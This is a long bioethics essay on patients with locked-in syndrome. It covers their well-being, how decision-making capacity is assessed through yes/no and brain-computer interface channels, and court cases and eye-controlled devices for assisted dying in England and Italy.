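The 18 unhappy people in Bruno's survey had a median of −4, so at least half of them rated their present lives as bad as the worst time they had ever known, or almost as bad. Tony Nicklinson, a paralysed British man who asked the High Court for euthanasia, called his life "dull, miserable, demeaning, undignified and intolerable". According to BioEdge's *Should people with locked-in syndrome be euthanased?*, he said that many small things had together ruined what was left of it. Most respondents to a French survey felt differently, but that is not evidence that he was mistaken about himself.

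Nobody can reliably tell from a locked-in person's circumstances whether they are unhappy. Together, the factors that Bruno and colleagues measured explained only 38% of the variation in well-being. Someone with a loving family, a comfortable home and good care may still be miserable. The survey could not account for personality, which may explain some of the remaining variation.

Some causes of unhappiness may be treatable. The unhappy group was more anxious and less satisfied with their mobility and recreation. Bruno and colleagues recommend treating anxiety more vigorously and doing more to get patients out and give them things to do. Rousseau and colleagues found that people who could drive an electric wheelchair tended to be happier six years later, though this could have been due to chance. Pain is another target for treatment. Of the 25 patients in pain in the survey by Bonin and colleagues,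 18 were being treated but rated the treatment only moderately effective, and 14 were willing to try methods such as hypnosis or meditation.

None of this shows that every unhappy patient would become happier with better care. The survey assessed each person only once, so anxiety may have made people unhappy, or unhappiness may have made them anxious. Some patients may have had good treatment for years and still want to die.

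### Asking newly paralysed patients to wait

Because locked-in patients may adapt to their condition, Bruno and colleagues propose a moratorium on early requests to die. Where euthanasia is legal, the law typically requires unbearable suffering and an irreversible situation. The paralysis may be permanent from the start, but they argue that no one can call the unhappiness irreversible until the patient's well-being has settled, which may take up to a year. Doctors would receive the request with sympathy, tell the patient that many people regain a happy life, and ask them to wait.

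Savulescu agrees that patients should wait to see how they adapt, but he objects to forcing them. If a competent person knows about this research and still does not want to wait, he would let them die, and he calls making them wait "hard paternalism". The two sides are closer than BioEdge's *Most locked-in patients are happy, study finds* suggests when it presents his letter to the journal as a blistering rebuttal. Bruno and colleagues write that doctors should "propose" a moratorium, which Savulescu could accept. But they also write that a request to die is valid only once the patient has had a chance to reach a steady state. Savulescu rejects this rule, under which a patient who declines to wait has not made a valid request.

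He adds that adults may refuse medical treatment even when their lives are good, as Jehovah's Witnesses do when they refuse blood. Someone who asks doctors to stop a ventilator does not need to prove that their unhappiness is permanent. Bruno's argument from irreversibility therefore applies much better to euthanasia than to refusing treatment.

The survey gives the moratorium less support than it may seem to. Everyone in it had been locked in for at least a year, so it included no one still in the proposed waiting period, and the one-year figure comes from other work. It also did not follow people who had asked early on to die. They may be less likely to adapt than others, and a doctor would most like to know how many of them are later glad to be alive. One person in Rousseau's study stopped wishing for euthanasia, which is encouraging, but this is a single case, and most people in that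 study had already been locked in for years when it began.

Doctors should therefore be careful about what they promise. Bruno and colleagues suggest assuring new patients of a "high chance" of regaining a happy and meaningful life. It would be more accurate to say that most of the long-term survivors who answered a survey rated their lives at or above the midpoint between their worst and best times, and that many others did not answer. This is still worth telling someone who believes that misery is certain, but it is not enough to justify overriding their wishes.

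How much a patient risks by waiting also depends on the disease. In the year after a stroke, patients often gain movement and learn better ways to communicate, so someone who still wants to die can ask more clearly. A person with ALS whose eye movements are failing may lose their only way of asking during a year's wait.

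## Judging decision-making capacity through a narrow channel

Savulescu would let a newly paralysed patient refuse to wait, but only if the patient is competent. Before doctors act on a serious request, someone has to judge whether the patient has decision-making capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. A patient may be able to choose between two painkillers but not decide about a ventilator, or may have capacity in the morning and lose it to exhaustion by evening. If a patient with capacity refuses treatment, doctors have to respect the refusal even when they think it unwise. If the patient lacks capacity, a proxy decides.

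### The four abilities

Peterson (2016), in *Assessing Decision-Making Capacity After Severe Brain Injury*, explains the abilities that make up capacity. Applied to a patient on a ventilator, they are:

- Understanding: taking in and remembering the relevant facts. The patient has to know that they would die without the machine, but not how it works.
- Appreciation: recognising that the facts apply to oneself, and foreseeing what each choice would lead to. After a stroke, some people deny that a limb is their own, and no explanation persuades them. They might describe paralysis perfectly well and still not accept that they have it.
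- Reasoning: weighing the options against one's own goals. What counts is how the patient reaches the decision, so a choice that appals the doctors can still be well reasoned.
- Expressing a choice: letting other people know which option one wants.

Peterson also discusses a fifth requirement, a reasonably stable set of values, without which a patient would have nothing to weigh the options against.

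The best-known test is the MacArthur interview, which Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum published in 1998. To test understanding, the clinician explains the illness, the recommended treatment with its risks and benefits, and the alternatives, and asks the patient to repeat each part in their own words. To test appreciation, the clinician asks whether the patient doubts any of it and, if so, why. To test reasoning, the clinician asks how the patient reached their choice and how it would affect their daily life. The clinician scores the answers, but no total counts as a pass. Poppe and Elger (2023) point out in *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions* that the verdict still depends on the clinician's judgement.

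Of the four abilities, only expressing a choice fits easily into a yes or no. A speaking patient has to state that stopping the ventilator means death, whereas a patient asked "Will you die if we stop it?" only has to agree. A patient who doubts the diagnosis might be deluded or might have noticed a real mistake, and the clinician can tell which only by hearing the reason. Peterson gives the example of a patient who wants two treatments that rule each other out. Conversation would reveal this sign of poor reasoning at once, but a patient who must pick one of two options can't say "both".

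### Patients who can spell

Many locked-in patients can take the ordinary interview. Poppe and Elger argue that, with a working speller, clinicians can assess capacity just as they would in anyone else who might have a cognitive impairment, only more slowly. How much more slowly depends on the channel. Suppose that the patient's answers come to 150 words, or about 900 characters with spaces:

- Typing by gaze at ten words a minute takes 15 minutes.
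- Blinking at Bauby's speed, two minutes a word, takes five hours.
- The completely locked-in man would need almost 15 hours of spelling, or about three weeks of daily sessions, since most of his sessions produced nothing intelligible.

A clinician can shorten the interview by using yes/no questions to test whether the patient understands the facts, and asking the patient to spell out only their reasons. *Keep treating me* takes 16 characters, including spaces, and a reason need not be much longer.

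*Assessing Decision-Making Capacity in Patients with Communication Impairments* (2016) recommends a similar order of work, based on one case. The team first establishes that the patient's answers are reliable, then looks for ways to get more information through, and finally uses other measures of capacity to make up for what the patient still cannot say. For example, a patient who has only used blinks might manage a letter board, and the team should check this before concluding that the patient cannot explain themselves.

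Researchers already accept consent that patients give with their eyes. In the Polish survey by Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues, the locked-in people who used eye trackers gave written consent through the devices. Joining a survey is a much smaller decision than stopping a ventilator, but a patient could use an eye tracker to explain either one.

### Testing the abilities with yes and no

Spelling is not an option for patients who can answer only through a brain scanner. As Graham notes, others presume that covertly aware patients lack capacity, because their brain injuries are severe and they are so hard to interview. In 2013 Peterson and colleagues argued that an assessment was possible in principle. Weijer and colleagues, a group that includes Peterson, set out the argument as follows:

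1. Each ability depends on simpler cognitive functions. To appreciate a choice, for instance, patients have to know where they are in space and time, relate information to themselves and not to someone else, and grasp the order of events.
2. Researchers can test many of these functions with a brain scanner, without any speech or movement.
3. A patient who has the functions that any medical decision requires goes on to a test of the particular decision. The team reads out a short medical scenario and asks yes/no questions about it.
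4. If the patient passes both stages, doctors have grounds to accept the decision, provided the stakes are not too high.

Peterson admits that the first stage cannot establish capacity. The memory tests that predict capacity in other patients require free recall. Imagining a walk through one's house also uses memory, but someone might manage one task and not the other. Good results at this stage are therefore a reason to continue, and most of the evidence for capacity has to come from the second stage.

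Some evidence suggests that such scenarios work, though it comes from other kinds of patients. In a comparison involving 80 geriatric patients, the verdicts from a scenario test usually matched clinicians' verdicts. Where they differed, the clinicians tended to be more lenient. This suggests that the scenario test is not easy to pass, but it cannot show which verdicts were right.

For patients who can answer only yes or no, Peterson proposes three kinds of question. Factual questions, such as "Do you have a shoulder injury?", test understanding. Counterfactual questions, such as "If you do not have the therapy, will your injury heal without complication?", test whether the patient can foresee consequences, which is part of appreciation. Decision questions record the choice. None of the three directly tests reasoning, the ability that matters most when a patient refuses advice. Peterson suggests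 that standard reasoning tests, adapted for the scanner, might partly address this.

The scanner also limits how much the team can ask. A question takes about six minutes, so the team can ask ten in an hour. Formal analysis takes at least a day, which is too late to follow up a puzzling answer. Weijer and colleagues planned to try the method on 20 healthy volunteers, with ten questions on understanding and appreciation and a pass mark of nine. If the scanner misread one answer in ten, a volunteer who knew every answer would fail about a quarter of the time.

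### The objection from Cabral and Illes

Cabral and Illes reject the proposal for people with traumatic brain injuries, arguing, according to Poppe and Elger, that communication through a brain scanner does not establish that these patients have capacity. Other critics stress that the patient can answer questions but not ask them. Ralf Jox makes this objection in the title of a commentary, "Interface cannot replace interlocution".

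A scan can wrongly suggest that a patient does not know something. In an experiment that Peterson describes, Bardin and colleagues showed a playing card to each of four brain-injured patients, one of them locked in. In the scanner, the patients heard a list of suits or faces and had to imagine swimming when they heard the right one. The researchers decoded every healthy volunteer's answer correctly but none of the patients'. Yet on the day of the scan, one patient had correctly identified her card, the ace of spades, by looking down.

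This result supports Cabral and Illes's doubts about scanner answers, but it shows that a failed scan is no evidence of incapacity. Peterson's claim that an assessment is possible in principle still holds, because a faster and more reliable channel would remove many of the difficulties. At ten questions an hour, however, a team could hardly assess someone's reasoning about a ventilator. Poppe and Elger add that the objection does not apply to everyone who is completely locked in, since many have ALS rather than a traumatic injury, and few interfaces use brain scanners. They accept that capacity will be difficult to assess through any unreliable channel.

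### A worked interview about stopping ventilation

In a hypothetical case, a man with ALS has asked, through a yes/no channel, to come off his ventilator. The channel has passed its control questions. A doctor tells him that he cannot live without the ventilator, that drugs will prevent breathlessness while the team stops the ventilator, that he will die soon afterwards, and that he can change his mind until then. She then asks him ten questions.

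| Question | Expected answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Could you live without the machine? | No | Understanding |
| 2. If we stop it, will you die soon afterwards? | Yes | Understanding |
| 3. Will we leave you to struggle for breath? | No | Understanding |
| 4. Can you change your mind before we stop it? | Yes | Understanding |
| 5. Do you believe what we have told you about your illness? | Yes | Appreciation |
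| 6. If we stop it this week, will you be here for your daughter's birthday next month? | No | Appreciation |
| 7. Why do you want to stop: pain, trouble communicating, worry about your family, or something else? | Any | Reasoning, in part |
| 8. If we could put that right, would you still want to stop? | Either | Reasoning, in part |
| 9. Do you want to ask us anything first? | Either | None, but it lets him raise a subject |
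| 10. Do you want to continue, stop, decide later, or do something else? | Any | Expressing a choice |

Question 6 is the most informative of those with a right answer. The doctor has not mentioned the birthday, so the patient has to work out the answer by applying what she said to his own life. If he were guessing, he would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting all of the first six questions right.

For questions 7 and 10, the doctor offers each option separately and he accepts or rejects it, so that he can have more than one reason. These two questions therefore need four answers each, and the interview needs 16 in all. With a control question after every second answer, the total is 24. Allowing ten seconds to read out each question or option and five minutes for the explanation, the interview would take:

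- about 12 minutes with an eye tracker, at 8 seconds an answer
- about 23 minutes with the sound-based interface, at 36 seconds an answer
- three one-hour sessions in a scanner, at ten answers an hour.

Repeating the interview on another day would double these times, and a tired patient would need breaks. Even so, an assessment with the first two channels takes less than an hour in total, which is not a great burden for a decision of this kind.

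This exchange leaves much of the patient's capacity untested. The doctor wrote the list of reasons, so if he picks "something else", she has to guess what he means. He has not had to think of a consequence on his own or explain why his reason outweighs the birthday. If he says that pain is the reason but would still want to stop if he had no pain, he may be confused or have a second reason that he cannot name. A depressed man might also give the same ten answers as one who was not depressed.

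Valid consent also has to be voluntary, and none of these questions shows whether his family has pressured him. The doctor could ask him about this with the family out of the room, unless his wife is the only person who can read his signals. If he can spell at all, the doctor would learn more from even a few words in answer to "Why?" than from several more yes/no questions.

### Cognitive impairment in ALS

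How thorough the interview has to be depends partly on how likely the disease is to have affected the patient's thinking. In the studies that Poppe and Elger cite, almost half of people with ALS had no cognitive impairment and 14% had dementia. If the figures apply to similar groups, a little over a third have a milder impairment, which may or may not affect a given decision.

These figures describe people with ALS in general and may not hold for those who are locked in. Impairment tends to worsen as the disease advances, especially when it affects the muscles of speech and swallowing, so impairment may be more common among locked-in patients. But people with dementia may be less likely to receive long-term ventilation and survive long enough to become locked in. Poppe and Elger cite evidence that some people remain unimpaired even in the complete locked-in state, and conclude that clinicians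 must assess each patient individually.

Frontotemporal dementia, the dementia that occurs in ALS, can change someone's personality and cause obsessions, poor insight and difficulty with planning. Poor insight mainly threatens a patient's appreciation of his situation, and difficulty with planning threatens his reasoning. He might know his name, the year and what a ventilator does, and still not grasp what it means that he will die. Simple factual questions are therefore least useful for detecting the main impairments that doctors need to look for in ALS.

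Researchers have adapted cognitive tests for patients who cannot speak or write, some using the P300 speller and others using eye tracking. Poppe and Elger think the speller is reliable enough to help assess capacity, though they acknowledge that its accuracy is disputed. *Auditory Electrooculogram-based Communication System for ALS Patients* mentions long-term studies in which the progress of the disease did not affect eye-tracking performance, but it also mentions reports of eye-movement problems that could make a tracker unusable.

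A good result on such a test is more informative than a bad one. The P300 speller requires sustained attention, so a patient with impaired attention may never be able to start the test, and a patient with sore eyes may do badly for reasons unrelated to thinking. Speed is also a poor guide when every answer takes half a minute. The fairest comparison is with healthy people using the same equipment.

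People paralyzed by a stroke need testing too, since the damage sometimes reaches the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as Zhang and colleagues note.

### When capacity remains uncertain

Some patients will give consistent answers without showing that they can reason about them. Walter Glannon has proposed a weaker standard of capacity and consent for patients in a minimally conscious state who have relatively high awareness. He thinks it could be enough for them to clearly express a preference about life-sustaining care through yes/no answers.

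Glannon himself gives the strongest reply in *Ethical issues with brain-computer interfaces* (2014), where he doubts that a yes or no can express the values behind a decision about life support. Someone can consistently prefer to stop life support without understanding what that involves, and under the weaker standard doctors might act on that preference. He also suggests that no interface may be sufficient without some interaction through behaviour. This goes too far, since a person who cannot move any muscle could never meet that requirement. The completely locked-in man's spelled requests show how much someone can express without moving.

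Poppe and Elger defend a narrower exception. If someone with ALS has long held a stable wish about what should happen in the complete locked-in state, doctors might accept less certain communication later, because the patient would only be repeating that wish. Patients could also train an interface while they can still answer by other means, and leave instructions on how to assess their capacity later. Such preparation seems wise whatever they choose. But a lower standard for confirming the old wish makes it harder for patients to change their minds. If a man once wrote that he would want treatment stopped and now wants to live, doctors should not require a clearer answer from him than they would have accepted to end his treatment.

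Joseph Fins proposes dividing the decision between patient and proxy when a severely brain-injured patient's capacity is unclear. He calls this a "mosaic". The patient's answers through a device are given some weight, so a doubtful "yes" can be considered without being treated as final, and the proxy supplies what the patient cannot express.

The main difficulty arises when the patient and the proxy disagree. Fins asks for a "proportionate and prudent balance", which does not tell a doctor what to do if a patient signals "continue" and his wife says he would have hated this. If she can always overrule him, there is no point in asking him. Graham explains that proxies should follow a written directive if there is one, otherwise try to work out what the patient would have chosen, and consider the patient's general interests only if that fails. But only 25–30% of people have a directive, and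 in practice proxies also consider the burden of care and what they would want themselves.

A partial solution is to require more evidence when a mistake would be harder to reverse. If a patient repeatedly signals that treatment should continue, doctors can follow that signal over a proxy's objection, because they can revisit the decision. If a patient's signal to stop is doubtful, they could require support from the proxy or from the patient's earlier statements. This protects patients from an irreversible error, but it makes someone who truly wants to stop depend on their family's agreement.

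Other proposals give the patient a role that changes over time. *Disorders of Consciousness, Agency, and Health Care Decision Making* models this on how adolescents gain a greater say as they mature. This suits people recovering from a brain injury better than people with ALS, who may need to make their most important decisions before their communication gets worse. *Empowering the voiceless* argues that the presumption of incapacity in patients with disorders of consciousness is no longer self-evident, and considers supported decision-making, in which a helper assists the patient instead of replacing them. In Peterson's version, a "medical trustee" may explain the options, interpret the answers or, if necessary, decide. Explaining the options is fairly safe, but a trustee who interprets the answers could end up supplying the message, as the helpers did in facilitated communication.

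### Whether higher stakes need a higher standard

Weijer and colleagues think the standard for capacity should rise with the stakes, and scanner-based assessments may be unsuitable for decisions about the end of life. Peterson would accept them only for low- and medium-stakes decisions, such as choosing physiotherapy or joining a study of the drug amantadine.

"A higher standard" can mean that doctors demand better reasoning from a patient who wants to stop a ventilator than from one who is choosing physiotherapy, or that they demand stronger evidence of the same abilities. The second is easier to defend. A patient deciding about death has more to understand but needn't be cleverer than other people, and a wrong verdict on their capacity does more harm. Peterson's limit is mainly of the second kind, since he bases it on the weakness of the evidence. Doctors can therefore often meet a higher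 standard by asking more questions on more days, and high stakes alone do not justify refusing to assess someone.

Wrongly finding that a patient lacks capacity can also do great harm, because doctors may then keep the patient on a machine for years against their will. That mistake is easier to correct than a death, but only while the patient can still ask to have the machine withdrawn. Doctors are more likely to question capacity when a patient refuses their advice than when the patient accepts it. But accepting a ventilator for life is also a serious decision, and a patient who agrees without understanding it has not given valid consent.

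Slow communication makes a wrongful finding of incapacity more likely. *Brain Computer Interfaces and Communication Disabilities* warns that people often confuse the ability to communicate with the ability to make one's own decisions. A doctor who waits ten seconds for an answer that takes 36 seconds may record that the patient is confused, and a patient who has no signal for "I don't understand the question" may seem not to understand the treatment.

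Clinicians can also judge patients to be more capable than they are. *Decision Making Capacity in the ICU* reports that clinicians of all kinds widely overestimated the capacity of intensive-care patients, compared with the patients' scores on a test. It quotes a philosopher who spent weeks in intensive care and answered questions appropriately, but thought afterwards that nobody should have considered her fit to take part in decisions. A newly locked-in patient is likely to be in a similar unit, perhaps ill, sedated and frightened, and may answer every control question correctly even if they lack capacity. Unless a decision is urgent, this is a reason to reassess the patient after they leave intensive care.

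## Acting on a request to stop treatment or to die

Once doctors accept that a patient wants to die and has the capacity to decide, what they may do depends on the help the patient needs. A patient on a ventilator can refuse to stay on it. In assisted suicide, other people provide a lethal drug and the patient takes it. In euthanasia, a doctor administers the drug at the patient's request.

| Route | What the patient has to do | Who performs the last act |
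|---|---|---|
| Refusing treatment | Communicate a refusal | Staff, who withdraw the treatment |
| Assisted suicide | Make a request, then carry out the final act | The patient |
| Euthanasia | Communicate a request | A doctor |

A locked-in patient who has a reliable yes/no channel can use it to refuse treatment. Refusal is also the most widely available option. Poppe and Elger note that it is legal in the vast majority of countries. They also note that everyone in the complete locked-in state depends on a ventilator and artificial feeding, so none of them needs assisted suicide to die. Some might still prefer assisted suicide because it gives them more control over when and how they die. But many people who are locked in after a brainstem stroke breathe on their own, so they have no ventilator to refuse.

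Switzerland, Oregon and several other American states require patients to take the lethal drug themselves. Doing so gives them a last chance to change their minds and shows that the decision is theirs. But the requirement excludes people too paralysed to take the drug. The Australian state of Victoria makes self-administration the default but allows a doctor to give the drug to someone who physically cannot take it.

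### Tony Nicklinson and Ms B

Tony Nicklinson, the British man who called his life intolerable, had a stroke in 2005 that left him able to move only his head and eyes. He spelled by blinking, first with a letter board and later with a computer. He did not need a ventilator. Under English law, a doctor who gave him a lethal drug would have committed murder, and anyone who helped him take one himself risked up to 14 years in prison. He asked the High Court to rule that a doctor could lawfully end his life.

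Ten years earlier, the same court had heard the case of Ms B, a paralysed woman whose hospital had refused her request to switch off her ventilator. The court found that she had capacity and that the hospital was treating her unlawfully, and doctors elsewhere then did as she asked. Ms B could speak, but a refusal spelled out in blinks would have had the same legal force.

The court refused Nicklinson's request in August 2012. He stopped eating, refused treatment and died of pneumonia six days later. Nobody doubted that he could decide or that he meant what he spelled. He lost because he was asking someone to kill him, whereas Ms B was asking doctors to stop treating her.

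The distinction between stopping treatment and killing a patient on request makes good sense from the doctor's side. Treating a competent adult who refuses is an assault, while declining to kill someone does not wrong them in that way. To the patient it can look arbitrary, since Nicklinson would have had a legal way to die if his stroke had also stopped his breathing.

His widow took the case to the Supreme Court. In 2014 the court declined, by seven votes to two, to declare the ban on assisting suicide incompatible with human rights law. The judges also discussed a machine that Nicklinson could have started through his computer to give himself a lethal drug. Lord Neuberger, the court's president, saw both a moral and a legal difference between a doctor giving the drug and a patient starting such a machine, because the patient would be the one acting. An Italian court later ordered a public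 body to build a device for this purpose.

### The case of "Libera"

"Libera", as the Italian press called her, was a woman from Tuscany with multiple sclerosis who was paralysed from the neck down but not locked in. When her case began, she could still have operated a device with her voice, mouth or eyes.

In Italy, both assisting a suicide and killing someone with their consent are crimes. In 2019 the Constitutional Court made an exception for assisting a suicide. The patient must have an irreversible illness, suffer in a way they find intolerable, depend on life-sustaining treatment and be able to decide freely. The public health service must confirm that these conditions are met and consult an ethics committee. The exception does not cover a doctor who administers the drug.

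Libera asked her local health authority for an assessment in March 2024. The authority first turned her down because she was not on life-sustaining treatment. It reversed its decision after the Constitutional Court ruled that treatment doctors have recommended and the patient has refused also counts. Libera had refused artificial feeding. Sky TG24 dates the approval to July 2024, but the court papers give 13 September for the medical commission's decision and 25 September for its final report. These dates may refer to different stages.

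She had permission to take the drug but could not start the infusion pump. She could in theory have swallowed it, but she had trouble swallowing and was terrified that it would go wrong. In March 2025 she asked a court in Florence to let her doctor give her the drug. The judge asked the Constitutional Court whether the ban on killing with consent was constitutional in a case like hers.

In the Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 132/2025* (2025), the government argued that a patient who lets someone else act loses control of the process, which matters if they want to put off their death at the last moment. Libera's lawyers replied that banning this treats equally ill people differently according to whether they can move. They added that people with a progressive disease might feel forced to die early, while they could still act for themselves.

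Two patients in a similar condition joined the case to oppose Libera. They wanted to remain the "exclusive and absolute masters" of any final act, and argued that an exception would weaken the law's protection of their lives. Libera's lawyers answered that nobody could force the procedure on them.

In July 2025 the Constitutional Court did not decide whether the ban was constitutional. It ruled the question inadmissible because the Florence judge had relied on a regional purchasing body's search for a suitable device when he should have consulted national experts. But it held that a patient who meets the conditions has a right to the health service's help, including suitable devices if they exist. Bucalo (2025), in *Una nuova declinazione del diritto del paziente ad autodeterminarsi*, suggests that a remark near the end of the ruling may begin a new interpretation of the patient's right to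 decide.

No company would develop a device, so the Florence court turned to Italy's National Research Council (CNR) in November 2025. The CNR adapted existing equipment and tested it at Libera's home on 27 February 2026. On 17 March the court told the health authority to make the device available to her doctor, and let Libera decide whether and when to use it. She died at home on 25 March, as Avvenire's *In Toscana il primo suicidio assistito con comando oculare* (2026) also reports, two years after her first request.

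In a statement published by Controradio on the day of the court's order, she called it hypocritical to let doctors accompany a person to death through days of deep sedation but forbid them to give a paralysed patient a drug that would end the suffering at once. The device left this objection unresolved. Because it allowed her to give herself the drug, the courts never had to decide whether a doctor could do it for her.

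### What is public about the safeguards

With this device, an accidental selection by gaze could be fatal. Tribunale di Firenze's *Ordinanza del 17.03.2026 per chiusura procedimento e fornitura a Libera* (2026) describes three protections:

- The patient has to complete a sequence of eye movements, which is meant to confirm that she is acting deliberately.
- The procedure can still be stopped before the final activation.
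- Technicians calibrated the eye tracker to her, in her own home.

A sequence is much safer than a single glance. Suppose a stray glance had a 1 in 20 chance of completing any one step. Three independent steps would reduce the risk to 1 in 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20). But if the tracker slipped and kept misreading where she was looking, the fault could affect every step, and the risk would be higher. The court's order gives no figure for accidental activation. According to Fanpage.it's *Come funziona il dispositivo a comando oculare del CNR*, no technical description was publicly available in March 2026.

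The Ministry of Health told the CNR that the device was not legally a medical device, because it was not meant to diagnose or treat an illness or otherwise protect health, but recommended tests at an accredited laboratory. The court went ahead without them because they would have taken too long for someone in Libera's condition, and it stressed that it was ruling on her case alone. This was a reasonable decision for one patient whose own doctor was present and whose device had passed a test at her bedside, but it would be a poor basis for using the device routinely.

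The eye sequence can confirm that a movement was deliberate, but not that the patient understands what the movement will do or is free from pressure. The medical commission had to assess those questions separately. The Constitutional Court added that a judge has to verify that the patient's decision is still free and informed, since an approval from 2024 is weak evidence of what someone wants in 2026.

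### A second patient and the certification of AICO

In August 2026 a court in Torre Annunziata, near Naples, ruled in favour of a woman with ALS whom the press called "Irene". She had met the conditions for assisted suicide but, like Libera, could not start a pump by hand. *Fine vita, donna con Sla ottiene il dispositivo per il suicidio assistito* (Luna, 2026) reports that she joined the hearing remotely and confirmed her wish to the judge with an eye tracker. Her health authority had searched the market twice without success, and the court ordered the Tuscan authority to lend it Libera's device.

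There was apparently no other device to lend. gonews.it's *Legge Fine Vita, Cnr* (2026) reports that the CNR's president told a Senate hearing in June that he knew of none on sale or in development. He added that the CNR was a research body and could not become a manufacturer.

On 3 December 2026 the Tuscan health authority announced that an accredited laboratory had certified the device, now called AICO (TG Toscana, *Suicidio assistito*, 2026; Pisanews, *Fine vita, l’Asl Toscana nord ovest certifica il dispositivo a controllo oculare*, 2026). The authority says it has since lent AICO to another region without a judge's involvement, and that health authorities in Tuscany can now use it without going to court. Neither report specifies what the laboratory tested or how often the device might misread a glance.

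NoiTV's *Fine vita anche per le persone immobilizzate* (2026) adds that the device was used in Campania, the region around Naples, after the certification. It is unclear whether the patient was Irene, because a judge had ordered the loan in her case.

TG Toscana describes AICO as a device for people who cannot move at all, but it works only for people who can direct their eyes, so someone in the complete locked-in state could not use it. The delay is also more dangerous for people with ALS than it was for Libera, because a patient who waits two years for a device may have lost control of their eyes by the time it arrives.

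### Whether a later choice could lengthen lives

Poppe and Elger want the law to treat an act carried out through a brain-computer interface like one carried out with a muscle. They argue that this could lead some people to live longer:

1. Someone with ALS who dreads being completely locked in, and who wants assisted suicide, has to act while they can still move.
2. They may still be enjoying life at that point.
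3. If they could rely on an interface to make the choice later, they would not have to die early. They might also accept a ventilator that they would otherwise refuse.
4. Some of them might find life in the complete locked-in state acceptable and never use the option.

Poppe and Elger cite a patient whom Andrea Kübler remembered from her doctoral research. He was locked in and still enjoyed life, but he wanted assisted suicide before he lost all movement. Kübler had recently met another patient who felt the same. Poppe and Elger acknowledge that they can only speculate about what the two patients would have done if able to choose later. They also suggest that having the option may improve people's lives by giving them some control, even if they don't wish to die.

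The argument is plausible, because people who dread a future state often misjudge it. But nobody has shown that patients live longer where the law allows a later choice. In many countries, patients on a ventilator can also postpone the decision without an interface, by writing in advance that they want ventilation to end when they can no longer communicate. An interface has the advantage of letting them experience the complete locked-in state before they decide, whereas a written instruction would take effect even if they turned out to be content.

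Poppe and Elger use legal responsibility to show that an act through an interface can count as the patient's own. If a person who harms someone else through an interface is liable for it, they argue, that person can also be responsible for an act that affects only themselves. This works when the interface has read the person's intention correctly. When it may have misread it, the comparison supports caution, because a court that doubted whether a defendant meant to cause harm would have to acquit.

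### What happens if the decoder fails

The argument depends on an interface that works when the patient needs it, and results so far give little reason to promise one. Birbaumer writes in *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!* (2024) that interfaces without implants still have high error rates in everyday settings and that researchers have rarely used implants in the complete locked-in state. The Dutch woman lost control of her implant before she lost her last movement. The completely locked-in man spelled something intelligible on only 44 of 135 days.

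A patient who put off dying because of such a promise could end up in the state they most feared, with no way to ask for anything. They would be worse off than if nobody had offered them the interface. Doctors should therefore tell patients that the interface may fail, and agree with them in advance on what to do if it does.

An interface could also make the opposite error and start a lethal infusion when the patient did not intend it. Poppe and Elger suggest that the final act could be typing a password or a longer sentence. With 30 characters available, eight random selections would match an eight-character password about once in 656 billion attempts. But the password would also block most genuine attempts, because at the average P300 accuracy of 74% per character, a patient would type all eight correctly only 9% of the time (0.74⁸). Word prediction would make typing easier but weaken the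 protection, since the software might complete a password that the patient had only begun.

A password also shows only that the patient meant to type it. For someone on a ventilator, it would be safer to use the interface to refuse treatment, because staff can check the refusal over several days before they act. Poppe and Elger mention a similar option for assisted dying, in which the law no longer requires self-administration and the patient uses the interface only to request a doctor's help. This would remove the risk that a machine acts on a single decoding error, but the patient would no longer perform the final act, which the two patients who opposed Libera wanted to keep under their own control.

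### Pressure on disabled people

Those two patients feared that the law would come to treat lives like theirs as less worth protecting. The philosopher J. David Velleman has described another way an option can harm people who do not want it. Once someone can choose to die, other people may expect them to justify staying alive. A locked-in patient who needs care day and night, and whose partner is exhausted, could feel this pressure even if nobody mentioned it.

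People on ventilators can refuse treatment, so they may already face this pressure. The danger is greater when the alternative to dying is poor care. If a health system will pay for an assisted death but not for ventilation at home, a patient's request may reflect the available options more than the patient's wishes. The gap in tracheostomy rates between Europe and Japan suggests that much can depend on local practice.

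Allowing assisted death may put pressure on patients to die, and banning it may push people to die earlier, while they can still act alone. These harms fall on different people, and no study has measured which is larger. Where assisted death is allowed, doctors can reduce the pressure by arranging good care before they discuss it, asking patients about their wishes without relatives present, and accepting "continue" without asking for reasons. Patients should also be able to say that they do not want anyone to raise the subject again.

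### Preparing while the patient can still answer

An advance directive states what someone wants to happen if they later lose the ability to decide. In Italy, according to a leaflet from Azienda USL Toscana Centro (2024), any adult with capacity can accept or refuse particular treatments in advance, after receiving adequate medical information, and can name a trustee to deal with doctors on their behalf.

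A patient can use an advance directive to refuse a ventilator, but assisted suicide requires the patient to perform the final act themselves. The rules for euthanasia vary, and Dutch law, for example, allows a written request to replace a spoken one when a patient can no longer express their will.

"I don't want to live locked in" is too vague to guide a doctor, because a locked-in person may be able to talk all day with an eye tracker. A person with ALS could answer more specific questions:

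- Which loss matters: speech, eye control or all communication?
- How long should the team keep trying to restore communication before it concludes that it cannot?
- Who may read the patient's signals, and who may not?
- How many control questions should a channel pass, and on how many days?
- What should happen if a later signal contradicts the directive?

Patients should review their answers as the disease progresses, since people often change their minds about treatment once they know what it is like. A short film of the patient confirming the answers with an eye tracker would help to show that they are the patient's own.

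Training with an interface should start at the same stage. While the patient can still answer with their eyes, the team can ask the same questions through both channels and count how often the interface is wrong. They can also train the decoder on answers they know to be correct. This was not possible for the completely locked-in man, who received his implant only after he had lost his last reliable means of communication.

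A patient who trains early with an interface may still lose the ability to use it later. The Dutch woman had used her implant for years when the signal faded. The team should therefore keep testing the interface and warn the patient when its accuracy begins to fall, so that the patient can update their directive while they can still communicate reliably.

### When a directive and a present signal conflict

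If a patient has capacity and a reliable channel, their present answer overrides their advance directive. The difficult cases arise when the patient's capacity or the channel's reliability is in doubt. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes an advance refusal invalid if the person has since done anything "clearly inconsistent" with it. The Act does not specify whether a doubtful signal through a decoder would count.

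The table applies the principle that doctors need stronger evidence for a step they cannot reverse.

| Directive | Present signal | What doctors could do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Continue | Keep treating, and ask again on other days |
| Continue | Stop | Keep treating while they test the channel and the patient's capacity, then stop if the answer holds up |
| Stop | Stop | Confirm the answer, accepting somewhat less evidence because the directive supports it |
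| Stop | None | Look for faults within the time the patient set, then follow the directive |

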